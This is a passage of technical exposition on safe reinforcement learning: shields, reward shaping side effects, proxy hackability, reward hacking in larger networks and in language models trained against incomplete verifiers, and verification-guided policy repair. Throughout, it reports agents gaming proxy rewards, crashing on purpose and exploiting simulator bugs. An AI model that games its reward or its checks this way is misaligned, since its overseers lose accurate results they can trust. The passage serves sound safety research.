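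The effect on reward depends on how strict the shield is. In the windy delivery task where an unshielded drone learned a risky path between buildings, Könighofer and colleagues also tested shields that limited risk to 0%, 3% and 5% over the next 20 steps. With a limit of 0%, the drone flew around the buildings and earned less reward. With 3% or 5%, it still flew between them but kept slightly further away. It learned faster and earned more than without a shield, because it wasted less time on routes that ended in crashes. A strict shield can also slow learning by keeping the agent away from states that would have helped it generalize.

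Removing the shield after training removes the guarantee. Suppose a shield always replaces the short route with the long one, and the training program records the result under the robot's original proposal. Proposing either route then appears to return 7.9, so training does not discourage the robot from proposing the short route. Without the shield, it could fall in 10% of its runs. If the robot instead chooses only from a list of allowed actions, it never tries the short route, so its network has no data on that route and may rank it highly.

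Alshiekh and colleagues keep using a shield to block unsafe actions after training. They also considered penalizing the agent for each forbidden action it proposes, but a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids those actions. In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, the learned policies were still unsafe without a shield at the end of training.

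## What side effects do rewards shaped for safety have?

Every bonus or penalty that a designer adds gives the agent another way to raise its reward. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the reward as written (the proxy) but badly on what the designer wanted (the true reward). The right remedy depends on how the agent raises its proxy reward.

### Loops

An agent can collect a bonus for progress repeatedly if it can undo the progress without penalty. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time, and the agent rode in circles.

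Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns 0.1 points for each meter it moves closer to the goal, loses nothing for moving away, and earns 10 points on arrival. From 50 meters away, riding straight to the goal earns 5 + 10 = 15 points. Riding in a circle 10 meters across takes the agent 10 meters closer and 10 meters back, so each lap earns 1 point. After 16 laps, the agent has earned more than it would have by riding straight to the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a similar case, in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

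Rewards written by language models can have this problem too. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write a reward for a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The reward gave 0.02 points for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in about 5% of runs. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, walking forward forever is worth up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 points, which would outweigh a goal worth 1 point.

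*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that potential-based shaping removes such loops. A simpler remedy is to give each bonus only once per run. Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus can still change which behavior is best. For the two-route robot, a bonus of 3 for the long route has this effect.

One-time bonuses don't suit tasks that are meant to repeat, such as a patrol. The method in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) rewards each step of progress through the automaton at most once between visits to an accepting state. A patrolling robot therefore has to complete a round before it can earn the same bonus again.

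### Ending a run early

Designers often penalize the agent for every step so that it doesn't waste time. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, and a crash loses 10 points and ends the run. With 20 steps left, finishing loses 20 points, so crashing scores higher. The best policy therefore crashes only when it is more than ten steps from the goal, and tests that start closer would not reveal the problem.

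A penalty above 20 is enough for this starting point, but a robot 50 steps away would need a penalty above 50. Some designers instead reward the agent for every step it survives, which can cause the opposite failure. With 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, surviving forever is worth 100 points, so an agent next to a goal worth 50 points would never enter it if doing so ended the run.

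A separate cost signal limits how often the robot crashes but doesn't remove its incentive to crash. If the designer replaces the crash penalty with a 5% limit on the probability of crashing, a crash saves the robot 20 points, so the best permitted policy crashes on purpose in 5% of its runs. To remove the incentive, the designer has to keep a large enough penalty in the reward.

### Refusing to act

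A penalty can also be too large. Suppose the two-route robot can instead stay home for a return of 0. With a penalty of c for a fall, the long route returns 7.9 − 0.01c, which is negative when c is above 790, so staying home is then better than taking the long route.

| Penalty for a fall | Best choice | Failure probability | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.2 | Short route | 10% | 90% |
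| 12.2 to 790 | Long route | 1% | 99% |
| Above 790 | Stay home | 0% | 0% |

At penalties above 790, the robot never sets out, although a policy that meets the 5% limit earns about 8.39. The range of suitable penalties is wide here, but in other cases there may be no suitable penalty. If choosing the long route reduced the reward by 9.1 points instead of 2, the robot would take the short route at any penalty below 90 and stay home at any above 90.

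Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a side effect of such a reward in the Atari game *Riverraid*, where the player flies a plane over a river. They rewarded agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Most of the larger networks learned to fly well, but some agents survived by exploiting a bug that held the plane in place at the start of the level.

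A separate cost signal works better here than it does against early ending. Staying home meets the 5% limit but earns no reward, so the best permitted policy sets out. Constrained training can also correct a multiplier that is too large, whereas a fixed penalty doesn't adjust. If the multiplier rises above 790, the robot stays home and doesn't fall, so training lowers the multiplier again.

### Postponing failure

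If the reward covers only a fixed period, the agent gains no reward for preventing failures after that period ends. For example, the bridge-maintenance policy checked with COOL-MC earns reward only during the first 20 years, for keeping bridges standing and spending little.

In this model, a neglected bridge loses at most one condition point per year. A bridge rated 5 with four years left therefore cannot fail before the end, and spending money on it only lowers the return. The best policy for this reward would not maintain the bridge, even if it were close to collapse in year 20. The trained policy, however, does some maintenance in every state it can reach.

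In the *COOL-MC* bridge study, Gross tested whether the policy had learned to neglect the bridges by changing its year input so that it always received a value between 16 and 19. The probability that a bridge fails within 20 years rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. Gross concludes that the policy cuts maintenance near the end of the 20 years, and classifies this as reward hacking. The evidence comes from a single training run. Some combinations of late years and bridge conditions may have been rare in training, so unfamiliar inputs could explain part of the increase.

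The usual query for the failure probability would not have isolated this behavior, because it also ends in year 20. Discounting has a similar effect even without a fixed end, because it reduces the weight of penalties for late failures.

### Which proxies are safe to optimize?

Skalse and colleagues asked when improving a policy on the proxy can never make it worse on the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

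J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Their main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies. Over this set, two rewards are unhackable only in trivial cases: either one of them gives every policy the same return, or both rank all policies identically.

The robot that can stay home shows how strict this is. Suppose the designer considers a fall as bad as losing 100 points, but sets the penalty to 90:

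| Policy | True return (penalty 100) | Proxy return (penalty 90) | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −1.00 | 0.00 | 10% |
| Long route | 6.90 | 7.00 | 1% |
| Stay home | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A: long 50%, home 50% | 3.45 | 3.50 | 0.5% |
| B: short 20%, long 51%, home 29% | 3.32 | 3.57 | 2.5% |

The long route is best under both rewards, but a training step from A to B would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

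The proof depends on expected return being linear. For any policy,

J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. For the robot, if x is the probability of the short route and y that of the long one, the true return is −x + 6.9y and the proxy return is 7y. On a graph with axes x and y, policies with the same return lie on a straight line. The lines for the two rewards have different slopes, so they cross, and between them lies a wedge of policies where one return is higher and the other lower.

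A policy that takes every action with nonzero probability can be changed slightly in any direction, including into the wedge. The wedge disappears only if the lines coincide and both returns rise in the same direction. Because the returns are linear, lines that coincide near one policy coincide everywhere, so both rewards rank all policies the same way. With more states and actions, the lines become higher-dimensional planes, but the same argument holds.

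Restricting the policies helps only if it removes the room for small changes in every direction. Restricting them to nearly optimal or almost deterministic policies still leaves that room, so the theorem holds in both cases.

With finitely many policies, such as all the deterministic ones, nontrivial unhackable pairs always exist. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the reward until two policies tie, just before they swap places in the ranking. For the robot, lowering the penalty from 100 to 90 makes the short route tie with staying home. The proxy then no longer distinguishes these two policies, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair among the three deterministic ones. With a penalty below 90, the proxy wrongly ranks the short route above staying home.

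A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. The definition counts every misordered pair, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to move between the two policies. In the example, an agent that found the optimal policy would do exactly what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. They recommend validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it, and they list constrained RL among the alternatives to maximizing a reward. The theorem does not cover a rule such as "earn as much as possible, but fail in at most 5% of runs", because it is not linear in the visit counts.

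### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Skalse and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues as the first peer-reviewed work to focus on reward hacking. The study tested nine flawed proxy rewards in *Riverraid* and in simulators for traffic, epidemic response and insulin dosing. For each proxy, it compared networks that differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly.

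In one traffic task, a self-driving car had to join a highway. The aim was to shorten the average commute, but the reward was a proxy, the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

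Four of the proxies differed from the true reward only in giving one term too little weight, much like a penalty that is too small. Of these, only the one that penalized lane changes too little made the true reward fall as networks grew. The other five proxies measured the wrong quantity or measured it in too small an area, and four of them made the true reward fall. With so few cases, the comparison is only suggestive. In *Riverraid*, a proxy that had seemed harmless with larger networks lowered the true reward when training lasted longer.

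A good result with one network is weak evidence that a larger network trained on the same reward will also do well, so the larger one needs to be checked separately.

### Rewards from language models

Wang and colleagues tested rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025, on 13 tasks. In one version, the model could revise its reward up to three times after short training runs. The table shows the share of successful runs in four grid worlds:

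| Task | No added reward | First attempt | After revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (8 × 8 grid) | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Key at the end of a corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Gap in a wall of lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

Added rewards helped most in tasks where the agent had to complete several steps in order. In the lava task, the only one of the four with an obvious hazard, agents succeeded less often with the first version of the added reward than with none, and revising it recovered only part of the loss. The success rate doesn't show how many of the failed runs ended in the lava.

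The revisions relied partly on an automatic warning about possible reward hacking, which appeared when the average return was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of runs succeeded. This rule would catch an agent that walks in circles, but it gave false alarms. In a small rerun of the corridor task, turning the warning off raised the success rate from 71% to 100%. When Wang and colleagues gave the first attempt the same detailed instructions as the revisions, revising had no statistically reliable benefit in a comparison of three language models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.

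Language models trained by RL also exploit their rewards. Many of these rewards come from a verifier, a program that checks the model's answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes an experiment with a deliberately incomplete verifier. The model has to replace six digits with six pairs of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checks only the last pair. A model that worked out this pair and guessed the others at random would always earn the full reward, but its answer would be completely correct only about once in a thousand tries. Training compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. Once every answer passes the verifier, the rewards are all equal and training does not push the model toward correct answers.

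For tasks without a single right answer, such as writing stories, the reward can be a score based on a list of criteria. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a small model directly on such scores raised its repetition score, a measure of repeated phrases, from 11.5 to 13.6, and some of its stories contained stray symbols mid-sentence. The paper's own method, which compares pairs of answers and makes the criteria harder over time, lowered the repetition score to 7.5.

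*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes giving less weight to rewards that are uncertain, either because value networks disagree or because human raters do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple simulated tasks with simulated raters. The method assumes that large errors in the reward come with high uncertainty, so it would probably not have helped in the bicycle example, where the bonus was wrong but perfectly consistent.

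### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in ordinary behavior. For example, when people drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. This relationship fails when a policy does something drivers hardly ever do, such as stopping permanently on the ramp. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) therefore penalize the agent for behaving differently from a trusted policy.

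Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and let D (the chi-squared divergence) measure how differently the new policy distributes its time over states and actions. They prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · D)) / r,

where both gains are relative to the trusted policy and measured in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy gain is 0.5. If D is 0.25, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.31 standard deviations. If D is 4, the bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen. If the new policy does something that the trusted one never does, D is infinite and the bound says nothing.

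The next table shows the true reward in three of the simulators from Pan and colleagues' study. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Trusted policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy, staying close | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.3 | −57.4 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Epidemic response | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

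Staying close to the trusted policy prevented the collapse in all three tasks and improved on that policy. These results use the best of several strengths for the penalty on D, and choosing it required the true reward, which designers normally can't measure.

Limiting the difference in action probabilities, as is common when training language models, was less effective. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the policy's actions but eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

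The bound applies to the average true reward, so it doesn't limit the failure probability. The method also needs a trusted policy that already behaves acceptably.

### What a formal check would expose

A formal check of the trained policy can detect many of these failures, but only with a suitable requirement. Each of the following policies could pass a plausible safety check:

| Behavior | Requirement it can meet | What would expose it |
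|---|---|---|
| Riding in circles or staying home | Falls with probability at most 5% | Requiring it to reach the goal with probability at least 95% |
| Crashing on purpose in 5% of runs | Crashes with probability at most 5% | Comparing it with the lowest crash probability any policy can achieve |
| Neglecting bridges in the last years | A bridge fails within 20 years with probability at most 5% | Checking a longer period, or the condition of the bridges in year 20 |
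| Stopping on the highway ramp | Cars collide with probability at most 5% | Limiting how long cars wait on the ramp |

The last row is the hardest to anticipate, because someone has to think of the waiting cars before writing the requirement. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constrained RL shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. Singha points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit its reward.

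The labels in a requirement can be wrong too. Singha gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for visible cleanliness and hides the trash. If the model labels a room "clean" whenever the camera detects no trash, a policy that hides all the trash meets the requirement "the room is eventually clean" with probability 1. A model that also records where the trash is would show that the room isn't clean.

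Errors in a simulator can make a check give the wrong result in the same way. In *Riverraid*, test runs in the buggy simulator would confirm that the stationary plane survives. A separate model without the bug could show what the same policy does once the plane starts to move.

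## Can the results of verification be used to correct a policy?

A failed check often shows where the policy goes wrong. A model checker can compute which states have the highest failure probability, and other verifiers can return a starting state from which the policy fails. Engineers can use these results to restrict what an agent learns, to adjust its reward, or to repair the finished policy.

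### Verifying a plan before learning

In *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) verify a coarse plan before letting the agent learn the details. In their main example, a robot collects flags in a building on its way to a goal area. Cameras watch four of the doorways, and the mission ends if one detects the robot. The robot must reach the goal with a probability of at least 75% and collect more than two flags on average. The second requirement rules out a robot so cautious that it collects hardly any flags.

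The model used for planning treats each room or hall as one location instead of a grid of positions, which reduces the number of states from 14,976 to 448. There are still about 4 × 10⁹⁹ possible plans, so Mason and colleagues generated 10,000 at random and checked each with PRISM. Only 14 met both requirements. The engineer picks one of these, and the training program removes every action that contradicts it. For example, if the plan never sends the robot into room A, the robot cannot step through the door to that room. The robot still has to learn where the flags are and where to cross each doorway.

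| Plan | Reaches the goal | Expected reward (mainly flags) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 4.01 |
| A | 90% | 2.85 |
| B | 81% | 3.62 |
| C | 78% | 4.50 |

The trained policies matched the values that PRISM had computed for their plans. With plan C, the robot did better on both measures than with unrestricted learning. Learning with a plan took 100,000 runs, whereas unrestricted learning did not find a policy as good as plan C's in over a billion.

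However, the guarantee depends on how well the robot learns. In the model, the robot is assumed to cross each doorway where the camera is least likely to detect it. At room A's only door, the detection probability is 6% at that spot and 18% in full view. If detections at each crossing are independent, the robot gets in and out undetected with probability 0.94² ≈ 88% at the best spot but only 0.82² ≈ 67% in full view, below the required 75%. A half-trained robot can therefore violate the requirement while following a verified plan. If the model used the highest detection probabilities instead, the guarantee would hold however the robot crossed, but fewer plans, perhaps none, would pass verification.

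The method can also keep a probability within a range. In a second example, a system talks a person with dementia through washing their hands. It should call a caregiver in 5% to 20% of cases, which gives the person regular attention without overburdening the staff. After unrestricted learning, the system called the caregiver in only 0.04% of cases. With three verified plans, the rates were 8%, 13% and 18%. PRISM had computed 17% for the last plan, and Mason and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete learning. In this example, learning took 100 million runs with the plans, compared with one million without them.

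### Changing the reward and checking again

A designer can also change the reward after a failed check, retrain the agent and repeat the check. Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, tried this on a 6 × 6 grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner while a learning adversary tried to collide with it. They compared plain Q-learning with two potentials for reward shaping, and with a rule that makes the agent take its second-best action when the adversary blocks the best one.

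| Method | Collisions at the end of training | Probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 41% | 0% |
| Shaping by distance to the goal | 5% | 10% |
| Shaping by past collisions in each cell | 30% | 0% |
| Avoidance rule | 0% | 0% |

The collision rates are counts from training. PRISM computed the other column from a Markov chain based on the trained agent's value estimates. The chain's states are the agent's 36 possible locations, so it has no state for a collision and cannot be used to compute a failure probability. Without a time limit, PRISM computed a 100% probability that the agent with distance shaping would reach the goal, although about 5% of that agent's training runs had ended in a collision. A chain that recorded both positions would have at most 1,296 states and could be used to compute the probability of a collision, provided the adversary's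 policy was also fixed. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues conclude that none of the four agents is safe.

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, use a statistical check during training to decide how much weight to give to safety. The designer sets a limit on the failure probability and a required confidence, such as 98%. The program starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely and updates this distribution after each batch of runs. The confidence c is the probability, under the updated distribution, that the requirement holds. Training maximizes

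w · return − (1 − w) · cost, where w = max(0, c − 0.98) / 0.02.

For the two-route robot with its 5% limit, c first exceeds 98% after 76 runs without a fall. Until then, training optimizes only for fewer falls. After 89 runs without a fall, it weights return and cost about equally.

This confidence can be misleading because the policy changes while the program is counting. Suppose early versions of the robot take the long route 1,000 times and fall 10 times, and later versions take the short route 400 times and fall 40 times. The program then computes about 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 5%, but the current policy fails in 10% of runs. Belzner and Wirsing therefore stop changing the policy before the final check and test it on new runs. In one of their two tasks, where the agent must stay close to a moving particle without touching it too often, training could still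 produce policies that violated the requirement.

### The repair loop

Repair changes a finished policy only as much as necessary. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) describes repair as a loop guided by counterexamples, which are starting states from which the policy reaches an unsafe state.

```
C := counterexamples found for the policy
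while the policy fails from some state in C:
    change the policy so that it is safe from every state in C,
        keeping its return as high as possible
    search for counterexamples to the new policy and add them to C
```

If the search always finds a counterexample when one exists, the loop can only end with a safe policy, because otherwise the search would add another counterexample to C and the loop would continue. If the search can miss counterexamples, the end of the loop does not prove that the policy is safe. Earlier counterexamples stay in C so that a later change to the policy cannot bring back a failure that an earlier change removed.

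Correcting a policy is difficult because an action's effect on safety may appear only many steps later. Boetius and Leue describe a method for doing this but report no experiments. The method trains a safety critic to estimate how close a run from each state will come to being unsafe. The critic can be wrong, so the method first corrects it on the known counterexamples, then uses it to change the policy, and repeats both steps until the policy is safe from every state in C. If the critic loses what it learned from earlier failures, the policy can alternate forever between two unsafe versions. Keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this.

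The loop assumes an environment without randomness, so each starting state is either safe or unsafe. The robot always starts at the fork, and it violates the requirement because its paths to a fall have a total probability above 5%. A counterexample for the robot would therefore have to be a set of paths, as in predicate abstraction.

### Why the loop may never stop

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives a simple example in which the repair loop never ends. It amounts to a car that keeps a gap of θ to the car in front and needs a braking distance x between 0 and 1. The car is safe if θ − x ≥ 0 for every x, so θ must be at least 1. The gap starts at 0, and each repair makes it just large enough for the counterexamples found so far.

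Suppose the search returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N, which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each value is a real counterexample because it is larger than the current gap. But the gap never reaches 1/2, so the loop never stops, although a gap of 1 would solve the problem. If the search returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, one repair would be enough.

Whether the worst counterexample is enough in general depends on the model:

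| Model | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models and single neurons | Worst | Yes |
| Neural networks with bounded inputs | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural networks with unbounded inputs | Worst | No |
| Linear models | Any | No |

For linear models with linear requirements, the worst counterexample is always at a corner of the input region. The region has finitely many corners, so the search eventually runs out of new ones. For a neural network, the worst counterexample can be anywhere in the region and can move after each repair.

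These results concern a network's output for a single input, so they do not cover the added difficulty of repairing a policy over many steps. In practice, using any counterexample instead of finding the worst one caused no apparent problems, and it was usually faster for the larger networks that Boetius and colleagues tested, which classified images or gave advice for avoiding aircraft collisions.

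### Repairing a controller cell by cell

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a repair procedure that always stops. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one action in each. The researchers train these controllers by gradient descent, like ordinary neural networks, but can convert them exactly into digital circuits. An engineer can then add a small circuit that changes the action in only one cell.

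The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute boxes that contain every state the system can reach, one time step after another, until a box overlaps the unsafe region.
2. Look for a different action that keeps the system safe from there. If none exists, go back one step and look for an action after which the system can stay safe for one step longer.
3. Choose an action for each affected cell so that all the repairs work together, while staying close to the original controller.
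4. Recompute the boxes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

ReachECO has to go back because a car may already be going too fast to stop when the verifier detects the problem. It always terminates, because there are only finitely many ways to assign actions to cells and each failure rules out the current one. It returns either a certificate or the answer "unknown", for example when it has gone back to the start without finding a safe action. The certificate proves that no run of the model from the starting region reaches an unsafe state, either within a time limit or at any time. This guarantee covers the worst case and involves no probabilities.

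The main test was a cruise controller that must not hit the car in front. Some methods also received the exact set of "lost" states, from which a collision is unavoidable. The results for ReachECO and both kinds of further training are averages over five controllers:

| Method | Given the lost states | Certificate | Seconds | Behavior changed | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8% | 0.036 |
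| Fine-tuning the same kind of controller | yes | yes | 25 | 97% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning ordinary networks | yes | yes | 1,760 | 48% | 0.036 |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 19 | 13% | 0.057 |
| Training ordinary networks for 200,000 more steps | no | no | 47 | 41% | 0.151 |

Among the methods that produced a certificate, ReachECO was the fastest and changed the smallest share of the behavior. Fine-tuned ordinary networks changed in more places, but by the same amount on average. REASSURE, an earlier method that adds a local patch to an ordinary network, changed only 1.2% of the behavior, but the verifier could not check the patched network. After 200,000 more training steps, none of the networks was safe in every test run, and some had lost much of their reward. Kresse and colleagues argue that retraining changes the whole policy and could introduce new failures, but they did not compare ReachECO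 with retraining from scratch.

In a spacecraft docking task, ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third, which before repair was safe in only 76% of test runs from the starting region, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In a third task, steering a car between obstacles, the original controller completed 1,000 test runs without a failure, but the verifier could not certify it. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, including some that the test runs almost never visited. These cells may have contained rare failures, or the boxes may have been too large. All three tasks have few state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when the procedure has to go back many steps.

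### New failures, repeated tests and narrow requirements

Correcting a neural network's action in one state can change its actions in others, because all states share the same weights. Local repairs avoid this, but they can still cause failures later in a run. For example, a robot that now turns right at a junction instead of left enters a corridor it never used to reach, and it may act unsafely there. The repaired policy therefore has to be checked in every state it can reach, not just on the old counterexamples. ReachECO does this when it recomputes the boxes.

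Repeating a statistical test after each repair weakens the confidence it provides, just as testing many policies does. Suppose a team repairs a policy until it passes the 59-run test for a 5% limit, and every version fails in slightly more than 5% of runs. The chance that at least one version passes within ten rounds is about 39%, even with new runs each time. Reusing the same 59 runs weakens confidence further, because the team can fix those cases without fixing any others.

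To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the team can divide the 5% chance of error among the rounds and use new runs each time. For up to ten rounds, each gets 0.5%, which requires 104 runs without a failure instead of 59. If the number of rounds is unknown, round k can get 5% / (k(k + 1)), since these shares never add up to more than 5%. The test then requires 72 runs in the first round, 151 in the tenth and 239 in the hundredth. Engineers can repeat a sound check any number of times without this adjustment.

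Repair can also fit a policy too closely to the requirement, much as the avoidance rule on the 6 × 6 grid prevented collisions but kept the agent from its goal. A second requirement, such as the minimum number of flags, rules out policies that are safe but useless. There is no complete remedy for shortcuts that nobody anticipated. An engineer can leave some requirements out of the repair and check them only at the end, but a requirement is no longer an independent test once she uses a failure to meet it to repair the policy again.
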